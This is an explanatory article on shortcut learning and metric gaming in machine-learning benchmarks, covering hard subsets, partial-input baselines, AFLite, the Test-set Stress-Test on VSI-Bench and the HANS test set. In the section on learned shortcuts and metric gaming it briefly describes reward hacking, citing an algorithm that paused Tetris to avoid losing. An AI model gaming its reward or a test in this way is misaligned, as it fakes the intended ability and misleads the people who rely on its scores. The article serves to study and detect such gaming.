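# Hard subsets and secondary metrics for detecting shortcuts and metric gaming in benchmarks

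## What is a shortcut, and how can a good average score hide one?

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing machine-learning models. It fixes a task, a collection of examples and a scoring method, so that results from different laboratories are comparable. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reduces the method to one trick: split the data into a training set, which the models learn from, and a test set, which is used only to rank them. Developers can do anything they like with the training set.

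*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components of a benchmark: a learning problem that defines what the model has to predict, a dataset split in this way, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a 1998 benchmark in which the model has to identify the handwritten digit in a small grey image. The metric is accuracy, the share of images the model labels correctly, and current methods reach about 99.87%.

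The score by which a benchmark ranks its entries is its primary metric, and it is usually an average. For a model f and a test set of n items, each with an input x and a right answer y, the average error is

error(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(x), y)

where ℓ is the penalty for answering f(x) when the right answer is y. If the penalty is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, accuracy is one minus this average. Every item has the same weight, and the total no longer shows which items the model got wrong.

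A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in a dataset but is not what the task's designers want to test. A high average score can therefore come from a shortcut rather than the intended ability. Secondary metrics are additional scores used to check what the primary metric rewards, and catching shortcuts is one of their main uses.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, collected many cases. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals, then did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and each hospital's pneumonia rate did the rest. They also tell of rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in wall colour, which a rat's eye can barely register. The rats were smelling the paint.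 (That story rests on a colleague's recollection from the early 1990s.)

The problem persists in models newer than the networks of 2020. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats it as well documented and cites work from 2025 in which language models fell back on familiar associations when arithmetic was written in unfamiliar symbols.

### Why a test set from the same source does not help

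In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star sat at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort such pictures correctly: go by the shape, go by the position, or count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules give the same answers on new pictures made the same way, so we can't use a score on those pictures to determine which rule the network learned. It had learned position, which the researchers discovered only by moving the shapes to other places, where accuracy fell to chance.

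A random split hides the shortcut because it leaves the training and test sets with roughly the same correlations. If 85% of long texts are positive in the training set, about 85% are positive in the test set too, so a rule based on length works about as well on both. A larger test set only gives a more precise measurement of how well the shortcut works.

An ordinary test set catches overfitting, where a model has in effect memorised its training examples and fails on new ones from the same source. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as rules that pass this test but fail on data that differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule works on both. Networks do not seem to learn the two kinds of rule equally readily. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained a network on digits in two colours, with colour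 as the shortcut. The network learned colour rapidly at the start of training, and the digit itself came to dominate only later.

None of this means that the average score is wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which it is a sound estimate of the error on further items from the same source:

- The test data are independent of the models.
- The items are independent samples from one unchanging distribution.
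- There are enough of them.

Independence fails when test items leak into the training data, and *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* cites evidence that models score higher on public mathematics benchmarks than on equivalent problems withheld from them. But a model that uses a shortcut can satisfy all three conditions, so its score of 85% can be accurate and still not justify a claim about ability. That claim needs further assumptions, which Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss under construct validity, a term from psychology. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a paper sceptical of AI in general, is right on the narrower point that low error on a fixed sample cannot show how a model will do once the distribution shifts.

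Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, found a shortcut in real text. He trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, to separate genuine from fake news in a collection of 10,083 Urdu articles. The fake articles averaged 117 words and the genuine ones 35, because the genuine ones tended to be short agency dispatches and the fakes longer opinion pieces. The model reached 92.9% accuracy on a held-out fifth of this collection. On a second Urdu collection, where both kinds of article are roughly 160 or 170 words long, its accuracy was 50.1%, which is chance, and it labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles fake.

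A length rule would produce this result, since every article in the second collection is long by the standards of the first. It is less certain how much of the collapse is due to length. When Haroon cut all articles to 50 words and trained the model again, accuracy on the original collection fell only to 92.2%, so the model evidently had other cues. However, the cut weakens the length signal without removing it, because a 50-word fake is still longer than the average genuine article. The two collections also differ in topic, with more cricket and film in the second.

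### An example in full

Suppose a test set has 500 positive texts and 500 negative texts, and that 85% of the positives are long and 85% of the negatives are short. The rule "long means positive" is then right about 425 long positives and 425 short negatives, and wrong about 75 short positives and 75 long negatives. The 150 texts it gets wrong are the conflicting items, meaning items on which following a named shortcut gives the wrong answer.

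System A chooses its answers using only length. System B uses the text, ignores length, and answers 80% of each kind of item correctly.

| Items | Number | System A correct | System B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length points to the right answer | 850 | 850 (100%) | 680 (80%) |
| Conflicting items | 150 | 0 (0%) | 120 (80%) |
| All items | 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 800 (80%) |

A leads B by five points on the primary metric, overall accuracy, but trails by 80 points on a secondary metric, accuracy on the conflicting items. The gap, which is the score on the other items minus the score on the conflicting items, is 100 points for A and zero for B.

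Averaging hides the shortcut because the conflicting items are a small share of the test set. Overall accuracy equals 0.85 times the accuracy on the 850 items plus 0.15 times the accuracy on the 150 conflicting items. A therefore loses only 15 points by failing every conflicting item, while B loses 20 through ordinary mistakes spread across the whole test set. A stays ahead as long as conflicting items make up less than a fifth of the test set. It is also impossible to calculate the accuracy on each group from overall accuracy alone. A system with 80% overall might score 0% on the conflicting items and 94% on the others, or 100% on the conflicting items and 76% on the others.

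The 150 items come from the same source as the other 850, which qualifies what the stars and moons seemed to show. The average over a same-source test set cannot expose the shortcut, but anyone who suspects length can find the evidence against A by sorting the items by length. Sorting by position would not have helped with the stars and moons, because position predicted the answer every time, so the researchers had to make new pictures.

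A hard subset consists of the test items on which a given shortcut or a deliberately limited model fails. Conflicting items are one kind of hard subset. SNLI Hard, part of a well-known collection of sentence pairs, is based on the failures of a limited model. The word "hard" is slightly misleading, because a short positive text may be easy for a person, and B does no worse on it than on any other text.

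An average can also hide unevenness that has nothing to do with shortcuts. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) grouped the questions of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks into clusters and measured how evenly 36 models performed across them. In ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, biology outweighs the other subjects, so a model that is good at biology can outscore one with a broader command of science. The biology questions are a fair test of biology, so this isn't a shortcut, but the total score is still misleading. They recommend publishing a measure of evenness next to it.

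Whether B is the better system depends on what the test is for. If the texts that users encounter always keep the same link between length and label, A will be right more often. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", but add that people often have clear expectations about it.

### Can the definition be made exact?

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but badly on systematically different data. This definition doesn't specify which different data should count. Li and colleagues try to improve on it with a quantity that anyone can compute for a given model.

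In their framework for two-class problems, a feature takes two values, as length does here (long or short). A core feature sorts the items exactly as the right answers do. To test whether length is a shortcut relative to the core feature, one looks at pairs of items on which the two features disagree. Some pairs differ in length but share the right answer, and a model that relies on length will wrongly give them different answers. Other pairs have the same length but different right answers, and the same model will wrongly give them the same answer.

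For each kind of pair, Li and colleagues compute S, the average score of all pairs of that kind. A pair scores 1 if the model gives both items the same answer and 0 if not, and it loses 1 point if the right answers are the same. Length is a shortcut for the model if S is lower for pairs that differ in length than for pairs that share it. The shortcut bias is half the difference between these two values of S and ranges from 0 to 1.

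System A gets the maximum bias, as one would hope. It separates every pair that differs in length, so S is 0 − 1 = −1, and it groups together every pair with the same length, so S is 1 − 0 = 1. The bias is (1 − (−1))/2 = 1.

System B is a more awkward case because it ignores length but still meets the literal definition of having a length shortcut. When two texts have the same right answer, B gives them the same answer if it is right on both or wrong on both. This happens in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, so S is −0.32. When the right answers differ, B gives both texts the same answer if it is wrong on exactly one of them. This happens in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs, so S is 0.32. The bias is 0.32.

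The whole 0.32 comes from B's ordinary errors. If we attach a coin flip to every text and test the coin in place of length, B's bias is again about 0.32. Similarly, a theorem in the paper shows that if a core feature exists, any model with accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has some shortcut relative to it, which covers practically every model anyone would want to test. A bias figure is therefore informative mainly when compared with the figure for a feature that cannot matter, such as the coin. The plain gap from the table, which is zero for B, separates the two systems more clearly. The formal version is right that reliance on a feature shows only where the feature and the right answer disagree, and I think this holds for any definition in this area.

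### Learned shortcuts and metric gaming

System A could be a network that learned to rely on length during training because length predicts the correct answers, without anyone planning it. It could also be a one-line program that counts words, submitted by a competition entrant who noticed the pattern. Both would give the same answers and get the same score. The entrant's version is metric gaming, which means raising a score by exploiting how the benchmark measures performance, without having the ability the score is meant to measure.

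The underlying problem is Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a reliable guide once people aim at it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it this general form. *Why machines will still not rule the world* lists three ways this happens with benchmarks: training on public data that include the test items, reporting results selectively, and tuning a model to its raters' tastes.

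Not all of this is deliberate. Manheim and Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants, and *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) credits them with distinguishing harmless drift between a measure and its goal from optimisation that targets the difference. Metric gaming is the second kind. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025), which discusses systems that many participants train jointly, treats gaming as a matter of incentives, which depend on the metric, what the organisers disclose and how they audit.

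An AI system can also game the metric. Geirhos and colleagues mention an algorithm that learned to pause Tetris so as never to lose, instead of learning to play. This is usually called reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines as optimisation that favours outputs with a high measured reward while doing worse on the true objective. Geirhos and colleagues count the Tetris case as a shortcut. That is reasonable as a description of training, because a system can earn reward without learning the skill by exploiting either a loophole in the scoring or a telltale feature in the data.

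Shortcuts and metric gaming call for different defences, though. Publishing a trained network's accuracy on the conflicting items does not change the network, but an entrant may well adapt to a secondary metric that counts towards the ranking. Some gaming also cannot be detected from any feature of the items. For example, an entrant who submits repeatedly and adjusts to each returned score can climb a leaderboard without using length, so sorting the texts by length will not reveal the gaming.

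## How can a weaker model pick out the hard items?

Sorting a test set by length only helps someone who already suspects length. When there is no suspect, a deliberately limited model can do the sorting. The method has three steps:

1. Train a model that cannot do the intended task, usually by withholding part of the input.
2. Run it on the test set, and call the items it gets right Easy and the rest Hard.
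3. Give other models the whole input, and score them on Easy and Hard separately.

A partial-input baseline is a model that gets only part of the input, too little to do the task. If it does much better than guessing, the part it received must contain a shortcut, even if the researcher doesn't know what the shortcut is.

### Guessing the label from one sentence

The method comes from work on natural language inference. In this task a system gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). In SNLI, a collection with about 550,000 training pairs, the premises are photo captions, and crowd workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each caption. Telling whether a hypothesis follows from a caption requires reading the caption.

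Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that classifies a text using only the words and pairs of adjacent words in it. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied genres, it scored 53.9% on genres in the training data and 52.3% on other genres, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

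The crowd workers' habits explain this. To write a contradiction quickly, they often added a negation or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For an entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or a cause. The instructions may have encouraged some of this. Their sample entailment for two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest signs of entailment.

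Hypothesis length also helped predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis had 9 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), while 60% of the entailed ones had 7 or fewer. Each label covers only about a third of the data, but about half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer were entailments. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that workers wrote many entailments by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appeared in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Length was less predictive in MultiNLI.

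They then retrained three of the best models of the time on the full sentence pairs and scored them on both parts of the SNLI test set:

| Model | All items | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 23.0 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 21.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 20.7 |

The pattern was the same on MultiNLI, where DIIN scored 87.6 on Easy and 64.1 on Hard for the familiar genres. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that these models relied heavily on clues in the hypothesis and that the field had overestimated its progress. The gap supports this, but DIIN also used the premise to some extent, since it scored 72.7 on SNLI Hard, where the hypothesis-only classifier scores zero by construction.

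The size of the gap is harder to interpret, partly because Easy contains lucky guesses. Suppose the classifier found a reliable clue in a share p of the items and guessed among three labels on the rest. Then p + (1 − p)/3 = 0.67, so p is about 0.5, and a quarter of the Easy items have no usable clue. These items make the two parts more alike than they would be if every Easy item had a clue.

*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) measured reliance on the hypothesis more directly. It paired the Easy and Hard hypotheses with uninformative premises, so that a model could no longer infer the answer from the premise. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, still differed by 23.3 points between the two sets, and it fell below chance on the Hard hypotheses. A model that lacked information would score around chance, so the lower score means that clues in those hypotheses led RoBERTa to wrong labels.

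### A stricter definition of a hard item

An item can end up in Hard because its clues point to the wrong label, or because it has no clues and the classifier guessed wrong. Only items with misleading clues are conflicting items in the sense used earlier for length. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tried to keep only those.

They searched the training hypotheses for patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed, that occur at least 50 times and usually with the same label (at least 80% of the time for SNLI). "Video games" qualifies, since 85.2% of hypotheses containing it are contradictions. A test item is hard if every such pattern in its hypothesis points to a wrong label, and easy if every one points to the right label. Items with mixed patterns, or none, belong to neither set.

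One of their hard items has a premise about a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat. The hypothesis is "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat", and the correct label is entailment. But the word "no" suggests contradiction, and the phrase "his way" suggests neutral.

All six models that Liu and colleagues tested scored lower on these items than on the 2018 Hard set, by about 7 to 10 points. RoBERTa scored 98.9 on the easy items, 82.7 on the 2018 set and 75.8 on the stricter one. InferSent, an older model, scored 69.3 on the 2018 set and 58.9 on the stricter one.

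Under the stricter definition, the SNLI test set has only 327 hard items and 1,760 easy ones. (This reverses the figures as the paper prints them, because patterns that are right more than 80% of the time in training are unlikely to mislead on 84% of the test items.) With 327 items, a score of 75.8 has a 95% margin of error of nearly 5 points. The patterns also miss clues that aren't short phrases, such as length. Still, they seem to capture most of the clues in the hypothesis, since a classifier that used only the patterns scored 64.4% on SNLI, against 67.2% for fastText in the same comparison.

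### The choice of limited model

A Hard set depends on the model that defined it. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) repeated the hypothesis-only test with T5-XXL, a far larger model than fastText. T5-XXL scored 70.9% on SNLI, only a little higher than fastText in 2018, but 64.2% on MultiNLI, about 10 points higher. Many MultiNLI items that counted as Hard in 2018 would therefore be Easy under the newer model. T5-XXL still scored 52.6% on ANLI and 51.6% on WANLI, two later datasets whose makers had tried to avoid such clues.

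For multiple-choice questions, the usual partial input is the answer options without the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 34% accuracy from the options alone on SuperGPQA, where chance is 10%, and 61% on a version of the MMLU knowledge test for which a language model wrote all the questions and options. The paper suggests that this shortcut works better when language models write the options.

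However, the method assumes that the limited model cannot do the task, and a strong language model may be able to do part of it from the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of models given only the options and found that some inferred the missing question and then answered it. That takes real knowledge, so accuracy without the question doesn't by itself prove that an item is flawed. The model may also have memorized the item. Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, counted an item as leaked into the training data if a panel of strong models all answered it correctly and confidently from the options alone. This filter removed 4.4% of MMLU.

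The apparent effect of shortcuts on accuracy can depend on whether we consider how the models found the answer. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed questions, gives three language models only the answer options and takes their majority vote. Models score much higher on the items that can be answered without the question. But when the toolkit also considers how the models got the answer, accuracy on the items it flags as shortcuts is, if anything, slightly lower than on the rest.

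The limited model can also be a smaller ordinary model that receives the whole input. *Fighting Bias with Bias* (Reif and Schwartz, 2023) used the small version of RoBERTa to select hard MultiNLI items in three ways. The large version scored 90.4% on the full set, 79.7% on the items that were hardest for a hypothesis-only model, and 71.9% on items whose label was in the minority among similar items. Its lowest score, 59.9%, was on the items that the small version had most trouble learning from the full sentence pair.

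The selection with the lowest score is not necessarily the best detector of shortcuts. A hypothesis-only model fails when the hypothesis doesn't reveal the label. A small model given both sentences also fails when the inference is difficult or the label is wrong, and a larger model of the same family is likely to do poorly on such items whether or not it uses a shortcut. Selection with the full input therefore finds a wider range of problems, but makes their cause harder to identify.

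### AFLite

AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) uses the full input and repeats the selection many times. Its inventors used it to build WinoGrande, a set of common-sense problems. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) added a theory and larger tests.

They start from a quantity called representation bias. Take a set S of items and describe each item by a list of numbers from a trained network. Fit a simple classifier to a random part of S and test it on the rest. The representation bias R(S) is the accuracy to expect on the held-out items, averaged over all such splits. The ideal filter would find the subset of at least n items with the lowest R, but there are far too many subsets to check. Fortunately R splits into contributions from single items:

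R(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ p(i)

Here |S| is the number of items and p(i), the predictability score of item i, is the chance that a classifier trained without item i gets it right. This suggests deleting the most predictable items, which AFLite does as follows:

1. Train a network on a small sample of the data (10% for SNLI) and set that sample aside. Use the network to turn every other item into a list of numbers.
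2. Split those items at random, fit a linear classifier to one part, and record its predictions on the other part. Repeat this for many random splits.
3. For each item, compute the share of its recorded predictions that were right. If the item was held out in 40 splits and the classifiers got it right in 36 of them, its score is 0.9.
4. Delete the k items with the highest scores, but spare any whose score is below a threshold.
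5. Go back to step 2 with the remaining items. Stop when fewer than k items reach the threshold, or when only n items are left.

Repeating the filtering matters because every deletion changes the correlations among the remaining items. Gururangan and colleagues had already noted that if someone deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and becomes a new shortcut for ruling out contradiction. When Le Bras and colleagues deleted the most predictable SNLI items in a single pass with a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the rest. After the full procedure, which left the same number of items, it scored 62.6%.

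RoBERTa scored 92.6% on the original SNLI, so filtering lowered its score by 30 points. Some of that drop could have come from training on less data, since the filter also cut the training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000. To check, Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 92,000 randomly chosen pairs, and it scored 88.3%. The smaller training set therefore accounts for about 4 of the 30 points, and the choice of items accounts for the other 26.

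Shortcuts account for only some of those 26 points. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove items that are simply easy. The filter also left some shortcuts in place. The accuracy of a hypothesis-only RoBERTa fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, still above the one third expected from random guessing.

AFLite normally filters a dataset before it is split into training and test sets. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, adapted it to filter only test items, using classifiers fitted to the training set. When they filtered MultiNLI with their strongest model, none of the 18 models they tested scored above 45%, though most had scored between 80% and 90% before. Filtering also lowered scores most for models that used the same pretrained network as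 the filter.

Gupta and colleagues filter for a different purpose, which is to remove items that no longer help to rank models. They delete most items that seven strong models all answer correctly with high confidence. Together with their other filters, this removed 69% of the ARC science questions and barely changed the ranking. The deleted items may be sound, so being "easy" in this sense does not imply that an item contains a shortcut.

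### Training on the test set

Fitting a limited model takes training data, but most benchmarks that test language models on images or video publish only test questions. Their designers usually rely on a blind run instead, in which a model answers the questions with the images removed. Errors in recording the answers can distort the results. An early version of the software behind *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) filled in some of the models' answers from the answer key. After this was corrected, the number of items on which all the models agreed with each other but not with the key rose elevenfold.

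A blind run shows what a model can already answer without the image, but not what it could learn from regularities in the questions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025; revised October 2026) proposes the Test-set Stress-Test to check for such learnable regularities.

Their main example is VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes, such as how many chairs are in a room or how long a table is. Most of the questions are generated from templates. The answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". Dishwashers average 90.4 cm in their longest dimension with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so a model that has learned the average can give a close estimate without the video.

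The test uses five-fold cross-validation:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five equal parts, called folds.
2. Fine-tune a language model on the text and right answers of four folds, without any images or video. Brown and colleagues use Qwen2-7B, a fairly small model.
3. Have it answer the questions in the remaining fold, and score each answer.
4. Repeat until each fold has been the remaining one once.

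Every question x now has a bias score s(x) from a model that never trained on that question. For multiple-choice questions, s(x) is the probability the model gives the right option. For numerical questions, it is a partial-credit score that rises as the estimate gets closer. The average of s(x) measures how well a model that has learned the benchmark's patterns can solve it from text alone. Subtracting the same model's zero-shot score, measured before fine-tuning, gives the improvement that came from training on the other questions.

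| Benchmark | Zero-shot | After training on other folds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(Brown and colleagues computed the differences before rounding.)

The subtraction can distinguish benchmarks that have similar blind scores before training. The blind model starts at 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench and 24.2 on MMStar. Training adds 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions but only 5.4 on MMStar, whose questions were chosen to require the image.

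MMMU, a collection of knowledge-heavy questions from many disciplines, shows the opposite pattern. GPT-4o, a much larger model, answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, but Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from the other folds. Brown and colleagues conclude that models' correct answers without the images come mostly from knowledge they already have. However, the change in Qwen2-7B's score is −0.7 when averaging probabilities but +5.4 when counting correct answers.

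The result also doesn't carry over to MMMU-Pro, the harder successor with ten options per question. Its makers first removed the MMMU questions that text-only models could answer, but *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* still reports 51% accuracy on MMMU-Pro without the image or the question.

Random folds may separate questions about the same scene, so the model could learn about the scene from one fold and use that knowledge in another. But when Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a scene in the same fold, the difference on VSI-Bench fell only from 17.9 to 17.0, so the shortcuts are mostly general patterns in the benchmark.

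### Pruning, and the random-removal control

Iterative Bias Pruning uses the bias scores to filter questions. It deletes a batch of the highest-scoring questions, reruns the diagnosis on the rest, and repeats until it uses up a fixed budget or no remaining score exceeds a threshold. The loop comes from AFLite, but here the limited model receives only the text. Designers can rank questions by s(x), which also catches those answerable from general knowledge, or by how much fine-tuning changed s(x), which targets what the model learns from the test set itself.

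Brown and colleagues made VSI-Bench-Debiased, the best-known product of this work, with handwritten filters instead of the algorithm. They wrote a separate filter for each type of question, using statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its category. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%.

They tested the result on LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model they had fine-tuned on 10,000 questions made from the same templates but with different scenes. This training had raised its score by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 points without it, so nearly all of the improvement was possible without seeing the video.

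| Questions | With video | Blind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,130 | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| The 2,362 kept | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| Random 46% | – | – | 12.4 on average |

The blind score falls partly by design, because the filters identify questions whose answers are easy to predict from text. The score with video also falls, since the model uses the same shortcuts when it has the video. The difference between the two scores, which rose from 12.4 to 16.7, is more informative because it shows how much the video adds.

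Removing questions at random shows how much of that rise could have come from shrinking the benchmark. The difference in the table is the average, over questions, of the score with video minus the blind score. A random subset has the same average in expectation, but chance variation grows as fewer questions remain, so the random subset has to be the same size as the filtered one. Ten random removals of 54% of the questions gave an average difference of 12.4 points, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The rise of 4.3 points is about seven times that standard deviation, so it must depend on which questions the filters removed.

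We can calculate from the table that the model averaged about 64 on the removed questions with video and 56 without. The video added about 9 points on these questions, compared with 16.7 on the questions that stayed, so the filters also removed questions on which the video helped.

Random removal does not control for changes in the mix of question types. The filters removed 86% of the medium relative-direction questions but only 2% of the easy ones, and that change alone could affect how much the video adds. Iterative Bias Pruning provides some evidence that the mix does not explain the whole effect. When it removed 54% of every question type, which preserves the mix, the difference rose to 14.1, compared with 12.2 after random removal. However, the algorithm raised the difference less than the handwritten filters did. A milder run, which removed about 1,000 questions and ranked only by answer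 format, left the difference at 12.4.

The results on MMMU show why the control is needed. After Iterative Bias Pruning removed 100 questions, the difference for another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, rose from 6.7 to 7.5. This rise could be due to chance, because 1,000 random removals of the same size gave differences from 4.6 to 8.8.

Across seven models, the rise on VSI-Bench was large only for the two with the highest blind scores, the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B and Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial reasoning. This is what one would expect if the filters mainly remove an advantage that the other models never had. But Brown and colleagues did not rerun the stress test on the pruned set. Their two versions of the test, one with a language model and one with a simpler statistical model, also picked largely different questions for removal, so there is no single correct pruned set.

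Researchers now use VSI-Bench-Debiased as a standard check. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its two models fell from 62.7 and 63.3 on the original VSI-Bench to 56.4 and 57.0 on the debiased version, and takes the modest drop as evidence of real spatial ability. The drop is close to the 5.4 points that LLaVA-Video-7B lost before any fine-tuning on the templates. Blind scores on both versions would be better evidence, because a score with video can fall for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

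*ReTAC* (2026) averages the scores of the eight tasks with equal weight, so the uneven removal of questions does not change the balance between tasks. The averaging does not correct for changes within a task, such as the relative-direction task in VSI-Bench, where the share of easy questions rose from 22% to 55% after pruning.

Pruning also leaves wrong answer keys uncorrected in the remaining questions. *ReVSI* (2026) identifies noisy 3D annotations underlying VSI-Bench and rebuilds the benchmark instead of pruning it. On the rebuilt version, fine-tuned models no longer show the large, consistent gains that earlier evaluations suggested.

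## How are hard sets built when the shortcut is known or suspected?

A designer who suspects a particular shortcut can build a hard set without a limited model. They can write new items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, edit existing items, sort them by an annotated feature, or keep a whole source of data out of training.

### Writing items that break a rule

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that natural language inference models relied on three simple rules that lead them to answer "entailment" too often.

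| Rule | The premise entails any hypothesis that is… | Premise | Hypothesis the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made only of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words in the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

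These rules work well on the MultiNLI training data, where 2,158 pairs fit the overlap rule and only 261 contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model could handle those with the negation by learning a separate rule and use overlap for everything else.

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). For each shortcut rule, they wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template. The rule being tested therefore gives the wrong answer on half of the 30,000 pairs. They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence is plausible, because a model could otherwise reject a hypothesis such as "The book read the student" without considering the premise.

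They trained four models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, which has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. Where the rules work, every model scored at least 93% on each part. On the conflicting items, where guessing would score 50%, the results were very different:

| Model | MultiNLI | Overlap rule fails | Subsequence rule fails | Constituent rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
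| ESIM | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT, a language model from 2018, averaged 97% where the rules work and 12% where they fail. Scores this far below chance mean that the models kept answering "entailment", as the rules predict. BERT did reject 39% of the false hypotheses built from a phrase like "the actor and the doctor", but none of those that swapped the subject and object.

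HANS is also harder for people than MultiNLI. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, while the same population scored 92% on MultiNLI. Three linguists scored 97% on HANS. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), so these rules don't seem to have caused their mistakes.

BERT learned to avoid the rules when McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to its training data, and it then scored about 100% on every part of HANS. This doesn't show that it had learned inference in general, because the improvement carried over only partly to a separate set of sentences with comparatives. BERT got every entailment in that set right before the extra training. On the non-entailment items, the training raised its accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. In another experiment, the training data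 included passive sentences only where the answer was non-entailment. BERT then got every entailed passive wrong, so it had probably replaced one shortcut with another.

HANS remains in use, but its overall score is easy to misread because always answering "entailment" earns 50%. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scores 52.4% overall after ordinary training, but only 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the three parts where the shortcut conflicts with the correct answer. The 9.5% score has a standard deviation of 9.8 points across training runs.

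Larger models do better on HANS. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) reports 78.9% for T5-3B after ordinary training and 84.5% with its method for reducing shortcuts. If these scores weight both halves of HANS equally, T5-3B must have scored at least 57.8% after ordinary training on the half where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, since it can't exceed 100% on the other. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports the two halves separately, so its results don't need this calculation.

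All of these scores come from models trained for the task, and the evidence on general-purpose language models is less direct. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that these models tend to be less accurate when the premise and hypothesis share fewer words. The models may rely on overlap, or those pairs may just be harder. HANS avoids this ambiguity because the hypotheses in both halves overlap completely with their premises.

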